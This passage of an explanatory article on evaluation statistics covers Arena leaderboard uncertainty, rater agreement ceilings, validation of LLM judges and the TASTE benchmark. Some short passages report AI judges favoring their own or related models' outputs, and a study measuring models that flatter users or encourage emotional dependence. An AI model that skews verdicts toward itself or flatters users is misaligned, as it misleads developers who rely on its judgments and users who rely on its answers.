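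Lee examined 34 pairs of models that had each received at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard. In 6 of the pairs, the win rate was within 10 points of 50 percent. The median distance from 50 percent among those 6 was 7.2 points, a difference that takes about 500 votes to detect. Pairs with this many votes are not typical. Lee suggests that pairs with a clear winner tend to attract more votes, so close contests may be more common among the other pairs.

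A study that finds no significant difference has therefore not shown that two systems are equally good. Lee recommends reporting the smallest difference the study could have detected. With 500 votes, that difference corresponds to an observed win rate of about 57 percent. If raters agree 72.6 percent of the time and all their disagreement is due to error, the true win rate would have to be about 61 percent to produce that observed rate.

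### Leaderboards where win rates approach 50 percent

Users of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) write a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to these votes and ignores any vote made after the models' names appear, according to its *FAQ*. On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

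Arena's scores use the chess rating scale, on which a lead of d points predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). The table applies this formula to late November scores from *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The last column uses Lee's formula and assumes no ties.

| Rank | Model | Score | Predicted win rate of the top model | Direct votes needed to detect it |
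|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,527 ± 10 | | |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1,520 ± 5 | 51.0% | 26,000 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1,512 ± 8 | 52.2% | 5,700 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,507 ± 6 | 52.9% | 3,200 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,501 ± 4 | 53.7% | 1,900 |

Even the tenth-ranked model should win about 46 percent of its matchups against the first. Arena does not need thousands of direct votes for every pair, because each model's results against other opponents also affect its score. But Gemini 4 Carbon had only 4,255 votes in total, too few to distinguish its score from Gemini 4 Argon's.

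A win rate near 50 percent puts no useful limit on agreement, because the inequality then requires only about 50 percent agreement, the level expected by chance. Such a win rate could mean that the two systems' answers are nearly identical, that they are very different but equally popular, or that each system is clearly better on half of the prompts. If stronger models produce answers that people find harder to tell apart, as GDPval suggests, rater error will shrink the remaining measured differences further.

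Separate leaderboards for different tasks can show some differences that an average hides. In late November, Gemini 4 Carbon was 25 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on text, a predicted win rate of about 54 percent. On front-end web development it was 53 points behind, or about 42 percent, although Arena tested Claude at a different reasoning setting there. A leaderboard that mixed the two tasks could show the models as almost equal.

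Arena's votes cannot show how much its users disagree about the same answers, because each pair of answers gets only one vote, from the person who wrote the prompt. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes the video leaderboards as the first to collect several votes on one pair, but since March 2026 only the prompt's writer can vote there as well. Voters know what their own prompts meant, which removes one source of disagreement. But without several votes on each pair, nobody can correct the scores for rater error.

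#### How Arena treats ties

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. Users can also vote that both answers are bad, and *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) treats those votes as ties in its analysis of Arena data. Under that treatment, two excellent answers and two useless ones have the same effect on the scores.

Arena also publishes a version of its text leaderboard that excludes ties. About 23 to 26 percent of the votes for each of the top eight models were ties, based on the difference in vote counts between this version and the full mid-November table. Excluding ties widened the gap between first and hundredth place from 87 to 113 points, but it also increased the uncertainty for the top model from ± 10 to ± 13 points, so the order did not become much more certain.

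Since May 2026, Arena's leaderboard has combined votes from contests that allow ties with votes from contests that don't. The contests without ties begin as ordinary chats with a single model, some of which Arena turns into contests between two models. It discards the result if the user skips the vote, so every vote it keeps from these chats favors one answer. Arena also found that users in these chats favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that gave the earlier answers. It estimates both biases when it fits the scores and adjusts for them.

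#### How Arena reports uncertainty

Each score has a confidence interval, and Arena uses these intervals to calculate a rank spread, the range from the best to the worst rank a model could plausibly have. A model's best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. In mid-November, the model in 24th place had a rank spread of 9 to 50, based on 3,995 votes.

Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their scores clearly differ. In mid-November, the top model's score interval ran from 1,516 to 1,536 and the fourth model's from 1,501 to 1,513, so the intervals did not overlap. But their rank spreads were 1 to 3 and 3 to 10. Either model could have been third, so they were tied by Arena's definition.

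The intervals around Arena scores measure uncertainty about the average vote, not disagreement among voters. In late November, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 ± 3 from about 84,000 votes. More votes would narrow that interval even if users remained just as divided. Since September 2025, Arena has tried to exclude arbitrary votes by removing those from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. This reduces rater error, but it could also exclude people with unusual tastes.

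When the leading models are nearly equal, a few votes can decide which one comes first. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers at MIT and IBM changed the top model by removing 2 of 57,477 Arena votes. In both votes, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked 43rd or lower. A Bradley–Terry model assigns such upsets a very low probability, so each one affects the scores more than a loss to a model with a similar score. The top two models, both versions of GPT-4, were so close that the change of leader is weak evidence of a difference in quality.

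#### Comparing a new version with an old one

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a model is better than the last, but the difference between the two versions' leaderboard scores can be a poor guide. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found this in 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 percent of their 7,797 decisive contests, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3 percent.

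With ties left out, the log odds of winning between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as large as their scores implied. But closely related models also tied more often, in 43 to 44 percent of votes, compared with 35 percent for unrelated models. Counting ties as half wins, as Arena does, reduced the multiplier to 1.19.

One possible explanation is that related models write in similar ways. A voter who likes long answers and one who likes short ones have less to disagree about when both answers are long, so more of their votes depend on quality. Similar wording predicted more decisive results, but Bakshi and colleagues could not separate this explanation from others.

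A developer choosing between two versions should therefore look at direct votes between them. The adjustment hardly matters when the difference is very small. A multiplier of 1.19, if it applied to Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, would raise the predicted win rate only from 51.0 to 51.2 percent.

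## Scoring language models as judges against human raters

Few developers can collect the thousands of human votes needed to compare two versions of a model, so many use an LLM judge instead. To justify this, they usually measure how often the judge agrees with a human rater and how often two human raters agree with each other. If the judge agrees with a rater at least as often as a second rater does, they conclude that it is good enough to replace people.

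### GPT-4 and the raters of MT-Bench

Zheng and colleagues made this argument for GPT-4 in 2023. They wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and collected answers from six models ranging from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers, with the people casting about 3,000 votes. The table shows the agreement rates on this benchmark, MT-Bench.

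| Comparisons | GPT-4 and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|
| First questions, ties dropped | 85% | 81% |
| First questions, a tie as a third answer | 66% | 63% |
| Follow-up questions, ties dropped | 85% | 82% |
| Follow-up questions, a tie as a third answer | 66% | 67% |

People usually quote the 4-point lead in the top row. It is based on 859 votes for GPT-4 and 479 for the human pairs, so the difference has a margin of error of about ±4 points even if every vote was independent. GPT-4 did about as well as a second person, but we can't conclude from these data that it did better.

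Dropping ties also helps a judge that contradicts itself, because verdicts that changed with the order of the answers counted as ties. The top row therefore leaves out the comparisons on which GPT-4 was inconsistent. On votes from Chatbot Arena with ties dropped, GPT-4 agreed with users 87 percent of the time, Claude-v1 84 percent and GPT-3.5 83 percent. With ties counted as a third answer, the figures fell to 64, 53 and 54 percent. The two weaker judges had reached a consistent verdict less often. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65 percent of the time when the answers were swapped, and Claude-v1 24 percent.

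Even a clear lead over the human agreement rate would not amount to superhuman judgment. If two raters agree 81 percent of the time, the agreement ceiling is between 81 and 89.4 percent, so a judge that usually predicts the majority's choice can beat a second rater without understanding the answers any better. If a large majority of raters always preferred the longer answer, a program that only counts words could beat a second rater.

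Zheng and colleagues conclude more narrowly that GPT-4's judgments "closely align with the majority of humans", and the ceiling on agreement supports this. If the same share of raters picks the majority's choice in every comparison, a judge that agrees with individual raters 85 percent of the time picks the majority's choice about 94 percent of the time, compared with 89 percent for a single rater. But GPT-4 also made errors that a careful person would not. In 20 judgments on 10 math questions, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference answer reduced the failures to 3.

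Researchers still use agreement between human raters as the pass mark for judges. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 judges and used the average kappa between people, 0.801, as the benchmark for "human-level" performance. It classed GPT-4.5, with a kappa of 0.806, as human-like. If the raters had two options and used them equally often, a judge could reach a kappa of up to √0.801, or about 0.89, so a judge at 0.806 might still be well below the maximum.

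### GDPval's automated grader

Replacing human raters with a model saves the most time when each judgment takes long to make. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, such as legal documents, spreadsheets and slide decks, from 44 occupations. The tasks take an experienced professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour. The researchers also trained an automated grader, built on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons.

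Each grade H is 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts on one piece of work is the average of

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two graders score 1 if they give the same grade, 0 if they prefer opposite sides, and one half if only one of them calls a tie. Experts' agreement averaged 70.8 percent with each other and 65.7 percent with the automated grader. The formula favors graders that often call ties, since one that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 percent.

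Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as only 5 points below human agreement. To compare it with the ceiling instead, we can treat each grade as answers to two yes-or-no questions: is the model's work at least as good as the human's, and is it better? A win is yes to both, a tie is yes only to the first, and a loss is no to both. The formula gives the share of these questions on which two graders match, so the range for two options applies. This puts the ceiling between 70.8 and 82.2 percent, and the grader between 5 and 16.5 points below it.

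These averages also combine easy and hard cases. Experts agreed more often with each other, and with the grader, about the work of weaker models, because it was easier to distinguish from a professional's. A developer evaluating a new, stronger model can expect less agreement than the averages suggest.

The grader did worst relative to the experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. The difficulty of judging good work can't fully explain this gap, because the experts faced the same difficulty. Patwardhan and colleagues connect the gap to research showing that models favor their own responses. But lower agreement alone doesn't show which side the grader favored. To find out, a developer has to compare the win rates that the grader and the experts give the same system.

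On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues compared the win rates models gave themselves with the win rates people gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 percent higher. But both also favored some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the researchers had too little data to conclude whether models favor themselves. More recently, the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that models preferred their own output to better human work.

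### Dividing a judge's kappa by the human kappa

Some researchers report a judge's agreement with human raters as a percentage of the raters' agreement with each other. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model browse shopping and banking websites as a simulated user and recommend improvements. Three experts labeled 43 of the recommendations as useful or not, and the researchers compared the majority label with the verdict of GPT-5.4, which served as the judge.

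Chowdhury and colleagues treat the average kappa between two experts, 0.724, as the ceiling. The judge's kappa was 0.484, so they conclude that it reached 67 percent of human agreement. A newer judge, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.591, or 82 percent.

These percentages are hard to interpret, mainly because the experts had discussed their labels. Their kappa was 0.38 when they worked independently and rose to 0.724 after they debated the recommendations and changed nine labels. If each change came from an expert who had been outvoted two to one, the majority labels stayed the same, and so did the judges' scores. But dividing those scores by 0.38 instead of 0.724 would put GPT-5.4 at 127 percent of human agreement and GPT-5.5 at 156 percent.

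The human kappa would be the wrong ceiling even if the experts had never talked to each other. It measures how well one expert's label predicts another's, while the judge had to predict the majority label of three experts, which is less noisy than a single expert's label. Suppose three independent raters have a kappa of 0.724 and say "useful" about half the time. A perfect predictor of the rater pool's preferences would have a kappa between 0.724 and 0.968 with their majority label, depending on the pattern of disagreement. GPT-5.4 would then reach 50 to 67 percent of the maximum and GPT-5.5 would reach 61 to 82 percent. The published percentages are the tops of these ranges.

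With 43 items, the judge's kappa is also very uncertain, with a margin of error of roughly ±0.26, and the difference between the two judges amounts to two or three recommendations. A developer would learn more from seeing how well the judge agrees with individual experts who had worked independently, alongside how well those experts agree with each other on the same items.

### Tests of whether a judge can replace a rater

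A fairer comparison gives the model judge and a human rater the same task. The Alternative Annotator Test (Alt-Test), which Calderon, Reichart and Dror published in 2025, leaves out one rater at a time and measures how well that rater and the judge each agree with the remaining raters. It then tests whether the judge does at least as well as the left-out rater, within a chosen margin. The same noise in the remaining raters' labels affects both scores, so the test doesn't require knowing the highest agreement that noise allows.

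Alt-Test requires the same people to label every item, which rarely happens in preference data. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of the 20 datasets they wanted to use did not meet the requirements of Alt-Test or a similar test. Their own version, AltRA-Test, needs at least three human labels per item but does not need to know who gave them. It works in five steps:

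1. Draw items at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the sample is as large as the dataset.
2. For each item, draw three of its human labels at random to form a panel.
3. Make a second version of each panel in which the judge's label replaces one of the three.
4. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human panels and for the mixed panels.
5. Subtract the human alpha from the mixed alpha and add the margin.

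The researchers repeated these steps 300 times for each judge and dataset. A judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95 percent of the repetitions. With panels of three, the margin is

0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

so the judge may increase disagreement within the panel by up to 10 percent. The margin is wider for subjective tasks because raters disagree more to begin with.

A judge can therefore pass with lower agreement than a human rater. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the judge, so if the margin lets the panel's disagreement rise by 10 percent, the judge can disagree with raters 15 percent more often than they disagree with each other. InstructGPT's raters disagreed on 27.4 percent of comparisons, so a judge could disagree with them on about 31.5 percent, or agree on about 68.5 percent, and still pass. By the same rough calculation, GDPval's grader would fall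 just short, with 65.7 percent agreement against the required 66.4 percent.

Omar and colleagues tested their method on simulated labels with known correct answers. With 200 items, it accepted 98 percent of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and less than 5 percent of those that were less accurate. The one real dataset with correct answers was a set of labeled images. On it, the method accepted eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person, and none of the 36 that were less accurate.

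The researchers then tested 18 language models on the 20 datasets, which include text, images, audio and video. Not every model could handle every format, so there were 201 pairs of judge and dataset. With a standard prompt that asked the model to reason before answering, judges passed in 71 pairs, or 35 percent. With the best prompt for each judge, they passed in 95, or 47 percent. Trying up to five methods gives a judge several chances to pass by luck, so 95 may be somewhat high. With the most successful single method, a majority vote over three prompts, judges passed in 83 pairs.

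Results depended more on the dataset than on the judge. Every judge passed on one dataset, CEBaB, and none passed on four others. On one of those four, *Loneliness*, the human panels had an alpha of 0.90, and no judge kept the mixed panels above 0.61 with the standard prompt. On MultiPref, the dataset of compared chatbot answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha from 0.28 to 0.33. In 49 of the 71 passing pairs, alpha was higher with the judge than without it. Omar and colleagues take this as a sign that such a judge is better than another person from the same pool. The judge is better at predicting that pool's ratings, for the same reason a model can exceed the agreement rate between raters.

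Passing the test means little when raters barely agree, because they share hardly any preference for a judge to preserve. In the simulations, even a judge that answered at random could pass when the human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Several of their preference datasets fall below this threshold, including one on AI-generated videos, which has an alpha of 0.04.

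Omar and colleagues also warn that a judge can pass while disagreeing with a smaller group of raters. The replaced label comes from a random member of the pool, so a judge that always agrees with a large majority will usually raise agreement. On DICES-350, a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed when the panels came from the whole pool. When the researchers tested 13 groups separately, defined by age, education, gender and race, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three judges failed among Latinx raters. These failures may reflect too little data as well as poor agreement, but the test on the whole pool showed no problem. The researchers propose testing each group separately, or using a stricter version of the test that also fails judges for raising agreement too much.

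### Items with several acceptable ratings

All of these comparisons count a judge as wrong when it gives a different answer from the rater, even if the rater would have accepted both. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show how much this matters in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*. They distinguish between asking raters to choose one option (forced choice) and asking them to mark every option they consider reasonable.

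Forced choices can hide the difference between disagreement and indifference. Suppose 60 percent of raters call a comment toxic and 40 percent call it not toxic. The raters may have firm and opposite views, or they may all consider both answers reasonable and have picked one only because they had to. If a judge answers "not toxic", 60 percent of raters would reject that answer in the first case and none would in the second.

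This can lead developers to choose the wrong judge. Suppose 70 of 100 comments have a clear answer and 30 could reasonably go either way. When unsure, raters tend to answer "not toxic".

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clear comments (70) | All correct | 15 wrong |
| Comments that could go either way (30) | Always "toxic" | Always "not toxic" |
| Agreement with raters' forced choices | 70% | 85% |
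| Answers that raters would accept | 100% | 85% |

Judge Y scores higher on the usual test because it resolves doubtful cases the way people do, even though it makes all of the real mistakes. The published version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, reports experiments with 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial models. Judges chosen for agreement with forced-choice ratings performed up to 31 percent worse than judges chosen using ratings that allowed several answers.

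Developers can avoid the problem by letting raters mark every acceptable rating, or by adding an option such as "maybe" and telling raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. A tie option works similarly in preference comparisons, although raters may also use it when they can't decide.

The MT-Bench results suggest roughly how many disagreements are of this kind. When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's judgment and asked whether it was reasonable. People said yes in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34 percent. GPT-4's verdicts matched the raters' own in 85 percent of comparisons without ties. If the 75 percent also applied to those comparisons, raters would have accepted about 96 percent of its verdicts. That estimate is probably too high, because reading a fluent argument for the other answer may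 have persuaded some raters.

### Ranking systems with an unreliable judge

Developers often care more about which system is better overall than about single comparisons. A judge that frequently disagrees with raters can still identify the better system if its errors favor neither one. Suppose raters prefer system A to system B in 60 percent of comparisons, and a judge reverses a rater's choice 30 percent of the time, whichever system the rater chose. The judge then chooses A with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54 percent. This understates A's lead but ranks the systems correctly. By Lee's formula, detecting the difference reliably takes about 1,640 comparisons, which a language model can make at low cost.

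Agreement also depends on how much the systems differ in quality. On MT-Bench, agreement between GPT-4 and people rose from 70 percent for closely matched systems to nearly 100 percent for very unequal ones. GPT-4's win rates for the six systems closely followed those from people. A judge validated on systems this different may be much worse at telling which of two versions of one model is better.

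The website study by Chowdhury and colleagues shows that rankings can be more stable than scores. They compared recommendations from three methods: their own simulated user, which sees the pages; an older one, which reads only the pages' code; and an analysis of the homepage alone. Replacing one judge with another changed every score by at least 12 percentage points but left the ranking of the methods the same.

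| Method | Judged useful by GPT-5.4 | Judged useful by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated user that sees the pages | 44.7% | 63.9% |
| Simulated user that reads the code | 23.8% | 39.5% |
| Homepage analysis | 14.1% | 26.9% |

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found similar stability on a larger scale. It measured how often 26 language models broke rules against behavior such as flattering users or encouraging emotional dependence, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main judge. When GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge instead, the rank correlation with the original order was at least 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. Judges from three companies would be unlikely to agree this closely if each strongly favored its own company's models. The models' violation rates also varied widely, from 13.8 to 67.3 percent. But agreement among judges does not show that people would rank the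 models the same way, since the judges may share a bias.

A judge's bias can change the ranking if it favors some systems over others, but not if it raises every system's score equally. When the bias does change the ranking, collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong result look more certain. The leading models' scores on Arena are so close that a judge with even a small preference for its own company's models could reorder them.

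*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge can reverse the order of systems better than itself. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and then grades other models by whether they match its answers. Two better models get the same 80 right, plus some of the 20 the judge got wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as errors, so it gives the more accurate of the two models the lower score.

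| | True score | Score from the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model that also gets 5 of the other 20 right | 85 | 95 |
| Model that also gets 15 of the other 20 right | 95 | 85 |

A model loses a point each time it corrects one of the judge's mistakes. Real models do not improve this neatly, but when Llama 3 70B graded ten leading models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, their ranking changed a great deal even though the judge itself answered 79 percent of the questions correctly.

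A judge that usually agrees with human raters can still rank systems in the wrong order. If its verdict matches the human one with probability r, its score for a system can be too high or too low by up to 1 − r. In the worst case, it overrates one system and underrates another by that amount, so it is guaranteed to rank two systems correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r). At 85 percent agreement, that is 30 percentage points. If nothing is known about the judge's errors, ranking systems 2 points apart reliably requires more than 99 percent agreement on each of them.

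### Correcting for known error rates

Developers can do better than the worst case by measuring the judge's errors. Let W be the win rate that raters would give a new system, p the probability that the judge prefers the new system when a rater does, and f the probability that the judge prefers it when a rater prefers the old one. The judge's own win rate for the new system, J, is then

J = pW + f(1 − W)

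Solving for W gives

W = (J − f)/(p − f)

Suppose the judge prefers the new system in 62 percent of comparisons. On a sample that people have also judged, it prefers the new system in 85 percent of the comparisons where people do (p) and in 35 percent of those where people prefer the other system (f). The corrected win rate is (0.62 − 0.35)/(0.85 − 0.35), or 54 percent. This judge agrees with raters about 76 percent of the time, more often than InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other, but it still overstates the new system's win rate by 8 percentage points.

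The calculation works with single votes, so it does not need a majority label for each comparison. Some of the errors counted against the judge will then be due to noise or minority preferences among the raters, but the result is still the share of the raters' votes that the new system would receive.

The correction is accurate only if the two error rates are. If f were really 45 percent for this system, the corrected win rate would be 42.5 percent, and the new system would lose. Rates measured on older systems can be wrong for a new one, especially if the judge favors models related to itself. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both error rates into its statistical estimate and offers a version that lets them differ between kinds of output.

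### How many human votes a judge can save

The safest approach is to measure the judge's bias again for each new system, which requires human ratings of that system's outputs. In prediction-powered inference, people rate a small random sample of outputs, and the judge scores both that sample and a much larger set. The developer estimates the judge's bias as its average score minus the human average on the small sample, then subtracts that bias from the judge's average on the large set. A refined version gives the judge's scores less weight when they predict human scores poorly.

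This removes the bias on average, but the estimate of the bias has its own sampling error. Dorner and colleagues prove that, in the usual setting with random samples, no unbiased method can do better than the refined version. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the refined version reduces the number of human votes needed by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones.

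If a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of human votes needed. Developers often face this limit with their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the researchers found savings of more than half only when leading models judged a much weaker one, and on MMLU they were often far smaller.

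Disagreement between raters also limits the savings. When two systems win about equally often, and a judge agrees with raters at rate c whichever system they prefer, ρ is 2c − 1. The table shows the largest possible savings.

| Judge's agreement with one rater | Human votes saved, at most |
|---|---|
| 60% | 4% |
| 66% | 10% |
| 72% | 19% |
| 85% | 49% |

If two raters agree at rate A, a language model judge's correlation with a single rater cannot exceed √(2A − 1), the same limit that applies to any other predictor. When the systems being compared are evenly matched, the share of human votes a judge can save is therefore at most the square of that limit, 2A − 1. For InstructGPT's raters this is 45 percent, so a study that needed 1,000 human votes without a judge would still need about 550 with a perfect one.

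Using a language model as a judge can save more human labels when people agree almost completely and judging is much easier than doing the task, as with checking a solution against a reference answer. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the system it evaluates could cut the number of human labels needed to as little as a quarter.

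## Ways to raise agreement and what each one changes

Disagreement among raters adds noise to reward-model accuracy, win rates and the scores of LLM judges, so developers often try to make raters agree more. Some methods remove rater error without changing what the score measures. Others change who the raters are, which outputs they compare or what standard they apply, so the score measures something different.

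Test-retest consistency helps tell these apart. For example, if InstructGPT's raters repeated their own choices 90 percent of the time, removing every random mistake would raise their agreement only from 72.6 to about 78 percent. A method that raised it to 85 percent must also have changed the raters, the comparisons or how the raters understood the task.

### Training and selecting raters

Training raters can raise agreement both by removing errors and by replacing the raters' own preferences with the developer's. With practice and feedback, raters learn to check facts and read to the end, so they make fewer errors. In the same sessions, they may also learn to favor the shorter of two correct answers because the developer prefers it.

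Selecting raters can raise agreement without making anyone more careful. Suppose 60 percent of candidates always prefer the shorter answer and 40 percent always prefer the longer one, so two random candidates agree 52 percent of the time. A developer who likes short answers hires only people who match the developer's own choices at least 75 percent of the time, which excludes everyone who prefers longer answers. Agreement and the ceiling both rise to 100 percent. If users resemble the original candidates, a model with a perfect score from the hired raters will still give 40 percent of users the answer they like less.

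OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters in a similar way, but its unscreened raters agreed with each other slightly more than the screened ones did. Testing raters on questions with checkable answers is safer, because people with unusual tastes can still pass.

Developers can also have trained and untrained raters judge the same comparisons. If training mainly removes random mistakes, most majority labels should stay the same, and a smaller share of the trained raters should disagree with them. If many majority labels change, the trained raters are probably applying a different standard.

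### Discussion among safety researchers

Discussion can correct a misreading, but it can also lead one person to give in to another. The AI Safety Taste Evaluation (*TASTE*, unrelated to the graphic-design dataset of the same name), a benchmark from August 2026, provides some evidence on how much discussion helps. Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton built it at Anthropic to test whether models can judge research proposals the way experienced safety researchers do.

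Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience took part, and four of them judged the proposals for each prompt. They scored each proposal from 1, typical of a language model, to 5, typical of a full-time safety researcher. They also marked their confidence for each prompt as weak, medium or strong. Judging took about six minutes per proposal. The four researchers for each prompt then split into two pairs, and each pair spent about four more minutes per proposal discussing disagreements before revising their scores.

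Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences only with those of the two people in the other pair, so a researcher who gave in to a partner would not automatically agree more with that other pair. In the website study by Chowdhury and colleagues, by contrast, the experts whose kappa rose had debated the labels with each other.

The table shows how often researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal, for proposals written for the same prompt.

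| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasize that agreement rose from 53 percent for all judgments before discussion to 68 percent for strong-confidence judgments after it. Discussion alone did not raise agreement, which was 49 percent afterward for all judgments. Agreement rose only for strong-confidence judgments, which made up about a fifth of the total.

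Even that increase is uncertain. The 68 percent comes from 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least ±12 points. Thirty of the 58 came from one researcher, whose agreement rate was 62 percent, compared with 59 percent for all of that researcher's judgments before discussion. The other researchers' rates mostly rose by more, but each supplied only two to eight comparisons.

A developer could also average two opinions without any discussion. When Baig and colleagues averaged each strongly confident researcher's first score with the partner's, agreement was 57 percent, no better than the 59 percent without averaging. They conclude that discussion adds something that averaging does not. But the average was tested on only 44 comparisons, so the gap between 57 percent and the 68 percent after discussion could be chance.

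Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' conversations and had a language model, Claude Fable 5, sort 129 disagreements from them by main cause.

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of relevant earlier work | 9% |
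| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far a proposal answers its prompt | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Discussion could plausibly resolve the misreadings, the gaps in knowledge and the two kinds of confusion, which together account for 37 percent of the disagreements. If resolving them had always produced agreement, the agreement rate for all judgments could have risen from 53 to about 70 percent. It did not rise at all, so the discussions either left many of these problems unresolved or moved the two pairs in different directions.

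Differences in weighting are genuine disagreement, since no fact would settle them. Different expectations about a technique are harder to classify, because careful researchers may disagree for years, but an experiment could eventually prove one side wrong.

### Filtering by confidence and score gap

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark only from pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence after discussion and scored at least two points apart. They used that researcher's preference as the correct answer. For pairs written for the same prompt, the two-point rule raised agreement from 68 to 83 percent but left only 18 of the 58 comparisons. For pairs written for different prompts, it raised agreement from 64 to 79 percent.

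The filters left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. After the researchers limited each proposal to ten appearances, 92 pairs remained. Other researchers' scores favored the labeled proposal 77.4 percent of the time, excluding seven ties.

This estimate depends on which pairs the researchers removed to enforce the limit. Removing other pairs would have given between 70 and 82 percent. Four proposals still appear ten times each, and agreement on the 52 pairs that don't include them is about 70 percent.

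The agreement estimate also depends on how it is calculated. Often no researcher outside the labeler's discussion pair had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score separately, sometimes from different people. If one scores strictly and the other generously, the comparison can favor the wrong proposal. The blog post about *TASTE* gives a second estimate of 83 percent, using only the 50 pairs for which one other researcher had scored both proposals. Because this is also a different set of pairs, differences in how strictly people score may explain only part of the gap between the two estimates.

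The confidence filter removes guesses and the score-gap filter removes pairs of proposals similar in quality, but neither makes a researcher more careful. The 77 percent therefore applies only to pairs that someone found easy to judge. A research manager choosing among several decent proposals would mostly face the kind of pairs that the filters removed.

Filtering judgments also affects whose judgments are kept. One of the ten researchers supplied 38 of the 92 correct answers, and four supplied none.

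### What the models' scores on TASTE mean

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Fable 5 did best, choosing the labeled proposal 60 percent of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst, with 41 percent. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so nearly all the scores are consistent with guessing. Newer models did not clearly do better than older ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, scored 56 percent, and Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, scored 51 percent.

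Noisy labels can't fully explain the low scores. A model that had learned what most safety researchers prefer should do well on pairs where other researchers support the label and badly on pairs where they oppose it. Fable 5 scored 64 percent on the 63 supported pairs and 56 percent on the 16 opposed pairs. Kimi K3 scored 57 and 56 percent, respectively.

The comparison with people is less clear than the figures of 60 and 77 percent suggest. The labels and the scores used to check them both came from researchers who had discussed the proposals with a partner, while each model worked alone. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 59 percent of the time on pairs from different prompts and 46 percent on pairs from the same prompt, using the same filters for confidence and score gap. These figures are close to the best models' scores, though the pairs were not exactly those in the benchmark.

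A model could score above 77 percent. The labels come from confident judgments, while the checks include judgments of any confidence, so the labels may be easier to predict. A model could also do better by learning one person's taste. When Baig and colleagues showed Kimi K3 earlier judgments by the same researchers, along with the instructions those researchers had received, it scored 66 percent, compared with 59 percent with the instructions alone. Claude Opus 5's score fell from 51 to 41 percent when the earlier judgments were added. Models that saw these examples often relied on which techniques a particular researcher liked, so their scores partly measure how well they can imitate a few people rather than how well they judge research.

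### Dropping comparisons that divide raters

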